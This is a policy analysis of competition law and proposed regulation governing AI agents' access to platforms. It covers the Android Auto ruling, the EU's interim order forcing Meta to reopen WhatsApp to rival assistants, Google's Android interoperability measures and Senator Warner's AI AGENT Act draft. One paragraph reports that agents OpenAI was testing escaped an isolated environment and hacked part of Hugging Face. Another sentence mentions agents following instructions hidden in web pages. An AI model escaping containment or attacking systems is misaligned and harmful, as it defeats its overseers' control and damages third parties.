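Public pressure helped restore Starshield's full speed for about two weeks. A company that loses access to a network in the EU may have a stronger remedy, because a competition authority can order a dominant firm to restore access. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a firm to become dominant on its merits but forbids it to abuse that position. One such abuse is refusal to supply, in which the firm denies rivals access to something they need.

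The European Commission and national authorities enforce Article 102 TFEU. On 3 September 2026 the Commission adopted its first guidelines on abuses that exclude competitors and withdrew its 2009 guidance, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which have final authority to interpret the article.

### What an authority has to prove

In a refusal case, the authority must establish the first four of these points, and the firm must then defend itself on the fifth.

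1. **Dominance.** The firm must be dominant in a particular market. The guidelines treat this as generally unlikely below a 40% share, though they don't rule it out, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026). AWS, with about 30% of the European cloud market, falls below that mark. A mobile operator, the only seller of SIM-swap checks on its own customers, is far above it if those checks count as a market.
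2. **Refusal.** A block or a ban in the terms of use is a refusal. So, potentially, is a price that nobody can afford to pay.
3. **Need for access.** The traditional rule is that access must be indispensable to the company asking for it. The courts have relaxed this for some platforms.
4. **Harm to competition.** The refusal must be capable of keeping rivals out or holding them back. It isn't enough that one company lost money.
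5. **No good justification.** The firm can argue that the refusal was objectively necessary, for example for security, or that it brought consumers benefits that outweigh the harm.

### Bronner and Android Auto

The strict rule that access must be indispensable comes from Bronner, a 1998 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted a larger rival to carry its paper in a home-delivery network. *Platforms of dominant companies and mandatory interoperability*, by the law firm Dirkzwager, lists the conditions for requiring access: the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition in the requesting company's market, it has no objective justification, and access is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The newspaper failed the test because it could still reach its readers by post and through shops. Few agent providers would pass, since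 most can find another shop or cloud provider.

The strictness is meant to protect investment, since a publisher that must deliver its rivals' papers has less reason to build a delivery network. That argument is weaker when a firm builds something for other companies to use, as Google did with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen.

In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an Italian app for finding and reserving charging points. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto. Google refused, first because it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later because of security and the cost of building a new template. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. Google challenged the fine, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 102.

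The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) held on 25 February 2025 that if a dominant firm developed a platform for other companies to use, refusing one of them access can be an abuse even if that company could do business without the platform. It is enough that access would make the company's app more attractive to consumers. JuicePass had succeeded without Android Auto, as Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains, but the court held that a refusal may still hinder the growth of competition. It left the Italian court to decide whether this refusal had done so.

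Under the judgment, Google could justify not building a template only if doing so would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or was technically impossible. Otherwise Google had to build one within a reasonable time and could charge for it, taking account of Enel's needs, the actual cost and Google's right to an appropriate benefit.

The law firm Ashurst warns against reading the Android Auto ruling as a general right of access, because an authority must still show that the refusal could harm competition (*Does the Essential Facilities Doctrine stand after the Android Auto ruling?*). According to PYMNTS, the competition law scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo thinks later cases will have to settle how far the ruling extends.

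### Why withdrawn access is easier to win back

Google had never allowed electric-car charging apps on Android Auto, so the Android Auto dispute concerned a first refusal on a platform open to other apps. A company that had access and lost it has a stronger case. The law firm Steptoe says an authority can more easily find an abuse when a firm withdraws access, especially to infrastructure it had opened voluntarily.

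| What the dominant firm did | What the authority must show about need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Built a system for itself and never opened it | Access is indispensable | An agent provider asks to use a bank's internal payment system |
| Built a system for other companies but refuses one of them | Access would make that company's product more attractive | A mobile operator sells SIM-swap checks but won't sell them to a particular fraud service |
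| Admitted a company, then shut it out | The same, with the earlier access as evidence | Meta removes rival AI assistants from WhatsApp |

A rival's earlier access helps an authority prove most of the points it has to. A platform that carried rivals' traffic for a year can't easily claim that doing so is impossible, though it can show that something has changed. The number of people who used the rival through the platform gives some idea of the harm. The authority can also take the terms of its order from the old contract, whereas in Android Auto someone still had to design a template and agree a price.

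An authority that makes it too hard to withdraw access could leave AI agents with fewer open platforms. A platform deciding whether to open an API to agents knows that it may not be able to close it again. It could reduce this risk by stating its conditions at the start or by announcing a trial with an end date, but a cautious firm might prefer not to open the API at all.

### Meta and the WhatsApp business API

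Businesses use the WhatsApp for Business API to connect their systems to WhatsApp, usually to answer customers. AI companies used it to offer their assistants on WhatsApp, where people could message ChatGPT as they would a friend. OpenAI said that 50 million people did so, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law*.

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the WhatsApp API's terms to ban AI companies whose main service is an assistant. Businesses could still use AI for supporting tasks such as customer service (Law Society of Ireland, *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy*, 2025). An airline could therefore keep its chatbot, but ChatGPT had to leave, and Meta AI became the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* and PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* describe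 the case (AT.41034).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta announces the ban |
| 4 December 2025 | The Commission opens its investigation |
| 15 January 2026 | The ban takes effect |
| 9 February 2026 | The Commission sends objections and warns of interim measures |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits rival assistants for a fee |
| 15 April 2026 | The Commission sends further objections, calling the fee equivalent to the ban |
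| 5 May 2026 | Meta puts its case at an oral hearing |
| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access |

Interim measures are temporary orders that a competition authority imposes before its final decision. The Commission must show an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent need to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition. Under the current rules, which date from 2004, it had used the power only once before, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. According to Steptoe, the Broadcom decision established that the harm may develop gradually and needn't be immediate.

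The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives the findings behind the June order. WhatsApp appeared to have been dominant in consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. Meta appeared to be abusing that position by refusing access to infrastructure it had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. The market for assistants was growing quickly, and newcomers could still challenge large firms, though perhaps only for a short time.

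Meta had five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October. It must keep them until the Commission's final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest, according to competition commissioner Teresa Ribera (2026) in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly turnover and penalize it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a firm with a yearly turnover of €180 billion, the daily penalty could reach about €25 million.

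### How the Commission answered Meta

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected three defences.

A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Total Telecom's *Let third party AI assistants access WhatsApp, EU tells Meta*, said AI companies don't need WhatsApp because people can reach assistants through app stores, operating systems, devices and websites. This is true of ChatGPT, which has its own app. But after the Android Auto ruling, having other routes doesn't settle the question, because the Commission can argue that Meta built the API for other companies and that being on WhatsApp makes an assistant more attractive.

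Meta also cited the technical strain that assistants put on its systems. This concern is reasonable, since an assistant exchanges far more messages with each person than an airline sending a boarding pass. But Meta had carried this traffic until January, and Ribera stressed that the order requires no new engineering. Meta's offer to readmit assistants for a fee also weakened its argument, since charging for messages doesn't reduce the strain each one causes. A fee could fund extra capacity, but then it should be based on the cost of that capacity. A message limit would have been another, milder safeguard.

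Meta's third argument was that the fee had restored meaningful access. Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. In a hypothetical case, if an assistant earns 50 cents a month from a typical user and sends that user 60 replies a month, any fee above about 0.8 cents a reply would consume all its income, before the cost of running the AI model. Meta AI doesn't face this problem, because Meta would be paying itself. A high enough fee can therefore exclude a rival as effectively as a ban, so anyone investigating a fee should compare it with what the rival earns from each user.

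Hancock reports in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that Meta also offered one free month of access in May. Few companies would rebuild a service for so short a period.

### Free access for very large rivals

Meta calls the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", according to the Associated Press story *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (ABC News, 2026). Meta objects that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies now get a paid product for free. Ribera confirmed that half of the complainants were American AI companies.

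The objection has some force. Android Auto lets a platform charge for access, and it is hard to see why Meta should carry OpenAI's messages at a loss forever. But the June order only restores the old terms while the Commission investigates, without setting a fair price. Those terms gave free access to small assistants such as Luzia and Poke as well as to ChatGPT. Letting Meta charge only the largest companies would have answered its complaint better, but the Commission would have needed time to decide which companies count as large and what they should pay. The final decision could still allow a reasonable fee.

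### The appeal, and whether WhatsApp is indispensable

Meta appealed the order to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm representing Meta. Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, say the case will test the Commission's rare use of interim measures. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend an order, so a company has to ask the court separately for a suspension. The last time the Commission imposed interim measures in a refusal case, the company won a suspension.

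In 2001, under older rules, the Commission ordered IMS Health, a pharmaceutical data company, to license its copyrighted map of German sales regions to competitors. Within months the court suspended the order, finding that the Commission's legal reasoning was seriously open to doubt and that the harm was not irreparable, and the Commission eventually withdrew it. Steptoe points out that Meta could make similar arguments by denying that the market for assistants was about to tip towards one firm. Meta's position is weaker in one respect, because the order against it restores an arrangement that Meta chose, while the Commission wanted IMS to grant a licence it had refused.

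The main investigation will require more proof. Steptoe says the decisive questions are whether access is "genuinely indispensable" or merely attractive, and whether withdrawing it eliminates effective competition. But Ashurst reads Android Auto to mean that the owner of an open platform can no longer defend itself by arguing that access is not indispensable.

The disagreement is about what Meta opened, and on this point the Commission has the better argument. Kirkwood notes that Meta designed the API for customer service and that chatbot companies adopted it for something else, so Meta can argue that it never built a platform for rival assistants. But Google had opened Android Auto only to media and messaging apps, and the court still held that it might have to admit a charging app. Meta had gone further than Google because it had actually carried the assistants.

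Harm to competition will be harder to prove. ChatGPT had a very large audience outside WhatsApp, so losing its 50 million WhatsApp users was unlikely to drive OpenAI from the market. The harm is more plausible for developers of small assistants who can't afford to persuade each user to download a separate app, and the Commission would be wise to build its case on them.

### Italy acted first

The Italian competition authority had opened its own case, A576, on 30 July 2025, before the ban existed. It suspected Meta of using WhatsApp's popularity to promote Meta AI by placing it in the app without users asking for it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes how, on 25 November, the authority widened the case to the new API terms and gave Meta a week to argue against interim measures.

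The authority proposed to suspend the ban and to stop Meta from changing WhatsApp in ways that would make Meta AI more prominent at competitors' expense. The second measure addressed a problem that an access order alone would not fix. A rival with full access to WhatsApp can still lose if Meta AI has a button at the top of the screen and the rival is one contact among hundreds.

Italy imposed its measures in December, according to SCL's *European Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*. Kirkwood reports that people in Italy could keep using other chatbots, and that Brazil's authority had secured a similar exemption. Elsewhere in the European Economic Area, the ban took effect in January and the Commission's order came almost five months later. The Commission left Italy out of its February objections because Italy had already acted, but PPC Land reports that the Commission later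 extended the case to Italy.

A national authority can be a good first choice for a company losing access, since it may act before the ban takes effect. But its order applies only in its own country, so a provider with users in ten countries would need either ten orders or one from the European Commission.

### The narrower American duty

Under American antitrust law, a firm, even a monopolist, may generally choose whom it deals with. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. A company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The Court upheld the verdict against the company.

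In *Trinko*, a 2004 case about Verizon's telephone network, the Supreme Court placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer boundary of liability and declined to extend it. Federal appeals courts have since read the exception narrowly. In the Federal Trade Commission's case against the chipmaker Qualcomm, the Ninth Circuit in 2020 described the exception as covering a firm that ends a voluntary and profitable arrangement, gives up short-term profit for no conceivable reason except to exclude rivals, and still sells the same product to other customers.

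Withdrawing access matters in both EU and US competition law, but the WhatsApp case shows how differently they can treat access that was free. Meta still offers its API to other businesses, which would help a rival in an American court. But Meta had carried assistants' messages for free, so it could argue that the arrangement was never profitable and that ending it sacrificed nothing. That argument might defeat the claim in the United States, whereas the EU order used free access as its baseline.

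Meta has already benefited from the American rule. The FTC accused Facebook of cutting off competing apps from its API. In June 2021 a federal judge held that a general policy of refusing competitors was lawful, and that the individual withdrawals, which dated from 2013, were too old for the injunction the FTC wanted. An AI agent provider refused access by Amazon or United in the United States would therefore have a difficult antitrust case. Perplexity won against Amazon under hacking law, and that victory gave Perplexity no right to Amazon's cooperation.

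### Where competition law falls short

Most platforms that refuse agents aren't dominant. An airline with 15% of its market can shut out every agent without breaching Article 102, even if travellers who hold its tickets can't change them anywhere else. An authority could define a narrower market for changing tickets already sold, but it would first have to explain why competition for the original sale doesn't protect travellers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) have a section on such after-markets. They also cover firms that are jointly dominant because of contracts, shared ownership or tacit coordination. That might matter if Aduna, which twelve mobile operators partly own, refused an agent provider, but ownership links alone wouldn't prove joint dominance.

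A competition case can take so long that restoring access no longer helps. Kirkwood cites a study for the Commission that found infringement investigations lasted almost four years on average. The Google Shopping case began in 2010, reached a decision in 2017 and ended in the Court of Justice in 2024. Even the interim order to Meta came nearly eight months after the ban was announced. The Commission rarely uses interim measures, though Ribera says it will do so again in similar circumstances. Few start-ups could plan around that, and those that return to WhatsApp risk losing access again, because the protection ends with the final decision and Meta may win.

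The Digital Markets Act could sometimes be faster. Meta is a designated gatekeeper for WhatsApp, but Steptoe explains that none of the Act's listed duties applied to this ban.

Competition law also helps users only indirectly. The guidelines aim to protect consumers, but they define consumers to include producers, wholesalers and retailers as well as the public. The order to Meta gives access rights to AI companies, so someone whose assistant disappears from WhatsApp can complain but can't insist on having it back. If a platform has no assistant of its own and refuses all agents equally, no competitor gains from the refusal, so harm to competition is much harder to show, even though the platform's users have lost just as much.

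Restored access also covers only what the platform once allowed. Under the June order, a person can again chat with ChatGPT inside WhatsApp, but the order doesn't let an agent log in to that person's account to read and answer a friend's messages.

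## Setting access rules in advance by regulation

Unlike a competition case, regulation can set the terms before a platform refuses anyone, and it can open functions that have always been closed. The people who write the rules then have to make choices that, in the WhatsApp case, the Commission could take from Meta's old terms:

1. **Who must open up.** A size threshold is easy to apply, but it can miss a chokepoint at a smaller firm.
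2. **Who gets access.** A rule that admits every developer will also admit some fraudsters.
3. **The price.** If access is free, the platform may end up paying for its rivals' traffic, while a high fee can work as a ban.
4. **Who vets the agents.** The platform, a government agency or an independent body could do it.
5. **What counts as a security reason.** If almost anything does, the platform has its veto back.
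6. **How fast an appeal runs.** A start-up may not survive a slow one, even if it wins.

Two detailed designs for access rules appeared in 2026. On 29 June, Senator Mark Warner released the discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would give people in the United States a right to use agents on large platforms, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On 16 July, the European Commission adopted measures specifying how Google must open its Android phone system to rival AI assistants.

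| Choice | Android measures | AI AGENT Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who must open up | Google, on every manufacturer's Android devices | Consumer platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers |
| Who gets access | AI services, which may need a certificate for five functions | Agents whose providers have registered with the FTC |
| Price | Free | FRAND (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory) terms, with fees for heavy use |
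| Who vets the agents | Google and outside certifiers | The FTC or certifiers that it recognises |
| Security reasons | Published conditions, or evidence of serious harm | The platform's own published standards |
| Time limits | Four weeks to assess an application | 180 days to evaluate a registration, and none for an appeal |

### Opening Android to rival assistants

The Digital Markets Act already requires Google, as a designated gatekeeper, to let other companies' products work with the features that Android controls. This duty is general, so the Commission can hold "specification proceedings" to spell out what a gatekeeper must do. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), about 60% of European mobile users have Android devices. Most people carry only one phone, so an assistant that works badly on their phone can't easily reach them another way.

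The measures cover 11 functions in four groups:

- **Starting the assistant.** Users can call a rival by holding the home button or saying its wake word, even when the screen is off.
- **Knowing the context.** With permission, a rival can use data that apps store on the phone, follow what is on the screen to make suggestions, and receive live input from the microphone and camera.
- **Acting.** It can carry out tasks that other apps make available, operate apps by imitating the user's taps in a separate window, and change system settings.
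- **Using the phone's resources.** It can call the AI models already on the phone, install its own, and keep working in the background.

On a phone opened up like this, the traveller whose flight was cancelled could say a rival assistant's wake word. The assistant could find the booking in the email app, open the airline's app in the background and choose a new flight. Android currently reserves most of this for Google's own Gemini. But the measures bind Google, not the airline, so United could keep its ban, though it might struggle to enforce the ban against software that taps through its app as a person would.

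Google must provide all 11 functions free, document them, and give rivals any new capability when its own services get it. In a parallel decision on sharing Google's search data, the Commission set a pricing formula instead, according to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Free access is easier to justify on Android because the functions run largely on a phone the user has already bought. Once Google has built the connections, supporting another assistant adds little to Google's costs.

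Google has until 1 August 2027 to open the functions, and until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for different wake words at once. For five of the functions, including screen automation and access to stored data, Google may first require an assistant to meet privacy and security conditions. It must publish the final conditions by 1 May 2027 and accept applications from that day. A developer that applies immediately should have an answer by 29 May, about two months before the functions must open.

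### Two opposite complaints about certification

Rivals have reason to worry about those five functions, which matter most to an assistant that acts for its user. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the decision, notes that Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. Some conditions are also hard to test, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of harmful practices, but nobody has defined how strong that evidence must be. When the Commission told Apple in March 2025 how to open iPhone features to connected devices, it refused to let Apple decide which companies could benefit.

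Google complains that it has too little control. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, its Android security chiefs, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), object that outside certifiers could admit an assistant without any oversight by Google or the phone's manufacturer. Both complaints could be accurate if Google chooses the certifiers but doesn't check each certificate. Because Google also sells its own assistant, Gemini, a body independent of Google would be better placed to appoint certifiers and hear appeals. Google could keep the power to suspend an assistant in an emergency, because whoever runs the system can act quickly.

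Kleidermacher and Liderman's best point is that any app can request the live feed from the microphone, camera and screen without a certificate. The Commission replies that rivals will need the same user consent as Google. But consent protects users poorly when a fraudster is on the phone talking them through the settings. It is also odd that Google may vet an assistant before it changes the screen brightness but not before it listens all day.

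They also object that users can bypass certification, even for screen automation. The bypass would help scammers, as they say, but it would also help people who run open-source agents that no company will pay to certify. Delaying the bypass by a day would disrupt many phone scams and only inconvenience those people.

Google also argues that the measures conflict with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to limit their products' exposure to attack. Apple (2026) raised similar conflicts in its May comments on the draft measures. Apple must follow the same article of the Digital Markets Act, so it has its own reasons to want a narrow reading. The Commission says that the cybersecurity law still applies and that Google may take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. Engineers and judges will therefore have to resolve the conflict separately for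 each function.

Supporters think the Commission chose the right functions. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, judged the April draft well targeted. The Open Markets Institute argues that without such rules, people in the EU would have only Gemini and Apple's Siri to choose from, because Google and Apple control over 99% of handsets there.

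On 28 September, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and the case (T-639/26) is pending, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Unless the court suspends the measures, Google has to keep preparing for August 2027. The decision carries no fine, but the Commission can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average sales on a company that disobeys the Act (Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*).

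### A right to appoint an agent

Warner's draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would apply to many companies at once. It would cover any consumer-facing service that had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. Users could appoint an agent to shop, post, manage settings and handle other online business on the service "on the same terms as a user".

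Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. U.S. Senate records list no co-sponsors and show that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The figures and procedures discussed here come from the June draft, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes as having the same main parts as the introduced bill. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends on 3 January 2027, so a senator will almost certainly have to introduce it again.

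The threshold would include Amazon and probably JPMorgan Chase. United carries well under 50 million passengers a month, so the law would cover it only if members of its loyalty scheme count as customers. The law probably wouldn't cover Cloudflare, which mostly serves businesses. But if Cloudflare's settings caused a covered shop to block agents, the shop would still be breaking the law. AI services also count, so ChatGPT might have to admit other companies' agents.

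Covered platforms would have to build and maintain a separate interface for agents. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's browser. Comet and Muse mostly work through the ordinary website, so their providers would have to adapt them to each platform's interface before they could benefit from the new right.

Access would be on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. A platform could set reasonable limits on requests and charge agents that exceed them. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. Fees would have to be proportionate to the platform's cost, the complexity of the access and the risk. Cost is fairly easy to audit, but risk is not, and a bank could cite high risk to justify a very high fee. An agent provider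 could ask the FTC to review the fee.

A platform with its own agent would have to offer rivals a functionally equivalent interface. If JPMorgan's Smart Cash can move savings, for example, an outside agent would have a strong claim to do the same, though the FTC could set narrower terms for financial services.

In return, agents would owe their users duties that no contract could waive. They couldn't benefit themselves at the user's expense or use the user's data for advertising, and they would have to keep a record of their actions. Warner's office says affiliate links could still be allowed if the agent puts the user's interests first. Meta might therefore be able to keep its cut of Muse's transactions, but it couldn't use Muse users' data to target adverts.

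### What happens after a refusal

Under the draft, a platform would write its own security standards and file them with the FTC, which would publish them. If the platform refused an agent for failing those standards, it would have to tell the agent's provider why and report the refusal to the FTC. These reports would also be public, with personal and commercially sensitive details removed. Researchers could then compare the reasons Amazon, the banks and the social networks give, instead of relying on press statements.

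The draft would give the provider 14 days to fix the fault, with the number in square brackets to show that it is provisional. The agent could stay locked out meanwhile. The draft sets no deadline for the platform to check the repair, so the time limit puts more pressure on the provider than on the platform.

The provider could also appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was "arbitrary, capricious, or not supported by the information submitted" by the platform. That test favours the platform, because a refusal can be mistaken without being arbitrary, and the FTC would start from the information the platform chose to submit.

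The draft also doesn't assign the losses when an agent makes a mistake or follows instructions hidden in a web page. Warner's office would have a working group of federal agencies develop proposals for that. Until Congress or a regulator settles it, JPMorgan and other platforms will have a good reason to hesitate to give agents access. Goodman thinks the bill depends on privacy and security safeguards that don't exist yet, which is probably why Warner began with a discussion draft.

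### How the draft could go wrong

Every provider would have to join a single register before its agent could use the new interfaces, and so would anyone who runs an agent only for themselves. Warner's office wants the register to keep out apps like the personality quiz that Cambridge Analytica used to harvest Facebook data. But if the FTC struck a provider off, every covered platform could refuse its agent at once. Today, an agent that Amazon blocks can still shop at Walmart.

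The president appoints the FTC's commissioners, so a government that wanted to exclude a provider would need to influence only one agency. The draft leaves the procedure for removing providers to future FTC rules.

Registration could also be slow. The FTC might let providers register by vouching for themselves, but it or a certifier would then have up to 180 days to evaluate them. The draft doesn't settle whether the agent may operate in the meantime. If Meta had applied on the day it launched Muse, it might have waited until 7 March 2027 for an answer.

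**The cost of proving safety.** If certification cost $200,000 a year, that would be about 7 cents for each of Muse's first 2.8 million downloads, but $40 per user for a start-up with 5,000 users. Penalties would also weigh more on small firms. The FTC would count every affected user as a separate violation and can currently seek more than $50,000 per violation, so an error that affected 1,000 users could in theory cost over $50 million, which Meta could absorb and a start-up could not.

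**Elastic security standards.** The draft limits a platform's standards to what is "reasonably necessary to address a threat" and consistent with best practice. The industry has little settled practice for agents, so the second condition would constrain platforms little. A platform could require a face scan before every step, or refuse any agent that runs in a data centre. Either rule would shut out Muse even though it applied equally to everyone.

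Real incidents will make such rules easier to defend. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack. Registration wouldn't have stopped them, because no user had appointed them and they weren't using an official interface. But a platform could still cite the attack to support almost any restriction.

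### Repairing it

The simplest way to fix the register is to have several certifiers and make approval by any one of them enough for registration. The FTC would then supervise the certifiers instead of deciding on every agent, and a provider wrongly refused by one certifier could go to another. Providers of bad agents could also seek out a lax certifier, so the FTC would need to retest a sample of certified agents and drop certifiers whose agents fail.

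The draft already allows more than one certifier and excludes any that gets most of its revenue from a single platform or agent provider. But a certifier could still qualify while earning 40% of its income from Amazon and 40% from Google. A cap on combined income from all large platforms and agent providers would prevent this, though certifiers would then need public money or fees from smaller firms.

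Platforms should also have to take an agent's certificate into account. Under the draft, the certificate creates a presumption that the agent meets its duties to its user, but a platform could still refuse the agent under its own security standards. If the presumption covered those standards too, a platform that refused a certified agent would have to show what the certifier had missed.

The draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to identify open protocols, or write model standards, for proving that a user has authorized an agent and for withdrawing that permission. Web Bot Auth could supply part of this, since it already identifies the agent's operator. But platforms would not have to adopt these protocols or standards. Requiring every covered platform to accept at least one common protocol would let a small provider build most of its connection once instead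 of separately for each platform.

If access rules set deadlines, they also need consequences for missing them. A platform could have 14 days to test a repaired agent, and the FTC could have four weeks to decide an appeal, the same time the Android measures allow for certifying an assistant. If either missed its deadline, the agent would get provisional access to low-risk tasks such as comparing prices. Payments to new recipients could stay blocked until someone had checked the agent.

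People who run an agent for themselves could be exempt from registration for anything they could do by hand. The account holder would remain responsible, and the platform could still limit the number of requests.

### Should there be a right of access at all?

Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, proposes a specific legal right for people to reach their data and the systems they depend on, using whatever tools they choose. Airlines use algorithms to set fares that earn as much as possible from their customers. An agent that compares dates and airlines would give travellers some power in return, but only if platforms let it in. Boulos argues that antitrust law can't guarantee this access because it deals with monopolists, and refusing agents is common across the industry. Anti-discrimination law doesn't help either, because platforms that refuse agents refuse them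 for all users.

Boulos heads policy at Imbue, a company that builds tools for AI agents, and would benefit from such a right. But the point about antitrust is sound, because most platforms that refuse agents aren't dominant.

Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, argues for leaving access terms to markets and contracts. A mandate would override private agreements and force companies to rebuild their systems before anyone has settled the standards. Agents also aren't quite like the human travel agents and personal shoppers to whom supporters compare them. A human travel agent has legal duties to the client, and one person can't send as many requests as the thousands of copies an AI agent's owner can run at once.

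Rinehart wrote this in February, and Warner's draft addresses part of it by allowing request limits and fees and by giving agents duties much like a travel agent's. The complaint about unsettled standards still applies, because the institute would have only 180 days to identify them and platforms would have to open within about a year.

In Rinehart's view, companies are already trying different rules. eBay bans agents that buy for people, Shopify requires a person to review the purchase, and Google has developed a shopping protocol with retailers including Target and Walmart. If shoppers like using agents, eBay will lose sales and may reconsider. A law that fixed one arrangement now might stop a better one from emerging.

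That argument works for shops, but it is much weaker for someone who already holds a United ticket, or whose salary and bills all go through one bank, because leaving is slow or impossible. The case for a legal right is therefore strongest where leaving is hard, but Warner's threshold measures size. It covers Amazon, even though shoppers can go to Walmart, and it may miss United. A test that also considered substitutes would fit better, but it would be slower and less predictable. The Commission took seven months to reach even a preliminary view on AWS and Azure under such a test.

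### Other measures

**A bar on favouring one's own agent.** This is narrower than a right of access, because a platform with no agent of its own could still refuse everyone else's, and it is also hard to enforce. On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for ranking its own services above rivals' in search. The decision is 153 pages long and covers nine services, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* (2026). CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), issued the same day, welcomed the decision but said that how compliance would work in practice was still unresolved.

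The comparison may be simpler for agents, at least where an interface either exists or doesn't. If Alexa can place an order on Amazon and Muse can't, the difference is clear without analysing a ranking.

**Separating ownership.** A law could bar a company from owning both a major platform and a general-purpose agent, so Google would have to sell either Android or Gemini. Android's new owner would have no assistant to protect, and regulators wouldn't have to police every function. But the new owner could still sell exclusive access to the highest bidder. Separation also wouldn't change the policies of United and Delta, which refuse agents even though they have no rival agent to sell. It is hard to win in court and harder to undo. In September 2025, a US judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised search declined to make it sell its Chrome browser.

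**Publicly run alternatives.** A public body could run a register of agents' keys, a certifier or a payment network. India's UPI payment system, which a non-profit company runs under the central bank's supervision, shows that such a network can reach a whole country. It also shows a limit of public networks, since most UPI payments start in one of two private apps, PhonePe and Google Pay. A public register would be cheap to run if it used the open format that Cloudflare published, and sites could use it instead of Cloudflare's own list. But no government can offer a substitute for United's record of a traveller's ticket, so a regulator would have to either make United open that record or leave the traveller to change the flight by hand.

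## Checking that promised access works in practice

A platform that has lost the right to refuse agents can still make access useless by charging more than a rival earns or building an interface that fails halfway through a task. This can also happen by accident, so whoever checks compliance has to start by measuring the effect on access.

| How access fails | What happens to the agent | What to measure |
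|---|---|---|
| High fees | Each task costs its provider more than it brings in, as the Commission said of Meta's WhatsApp fee | Price per task against income per user |
| Low request limits | It runs out of requests partway through a fare search | Share of requests refused for volume |
| Extra warning screens | Its user gives up before approving access | Share of started approvals that users finish |
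| Missing functions | It can read a standing order but can't cancel it | Tasks open only to the platform's own agent |
| Slow or unstable interface | Its session times out | Success rate and delay |
| Sudden changes of terms | Its provider has to rebuild the connection | Days of notice |

Small obstacles add up. If one user in ten gives up at each extra screen, about 27% will give up over three screens, even though each screen may look reasonable on its own.

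Banks offer the best evidence, because governments began requiring them to share customers' data well before personal agents existed. The UK's mandate has been in force since 2018, while opponents of the American one challenged it in court as soon as the regulator adopted it.

### Nine British banks and one standard

In February 2017 the CMA ordered the UK's nine largest banks to let customers share account data with other firms, and to let those firms start payments, with the customer's explicit consent. The banks had to fund a new body, now called Open Banking Limited, to write a shared technical standard. A trustee turned the order's general principles into a list of tasks with dates for the CMA to approve.

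Baker (2022), a CMA director who wrote *Open Banking Lessons Learned Review* for the agency, thinks general principles were the right choice because nobody could specify such a new technology in detail. But the principles also left the banks room to argue about what the order covered. Although the CMA expected the work to end in January 2018, the last three banks, Danske Bank, Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Bank, finished the required functions in 2024 (Payment Expert, 2024). For more than six years, a firm relying on the mandate could find that a function worked at one bank and not at another.

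Supervision also cost far more than planned. The CMA expected the central body to cost the industry no more than £20 million, but the bill had passed £150 million by 2021. Three to six CMA staff oversaw the project alongside other work. The trustee ran the body that was building the system while checking whether the banks complied, and for most of that time the body had a board of two. An independent investigation found in 2021 that the trustee had not ensured that the body was properly managed.

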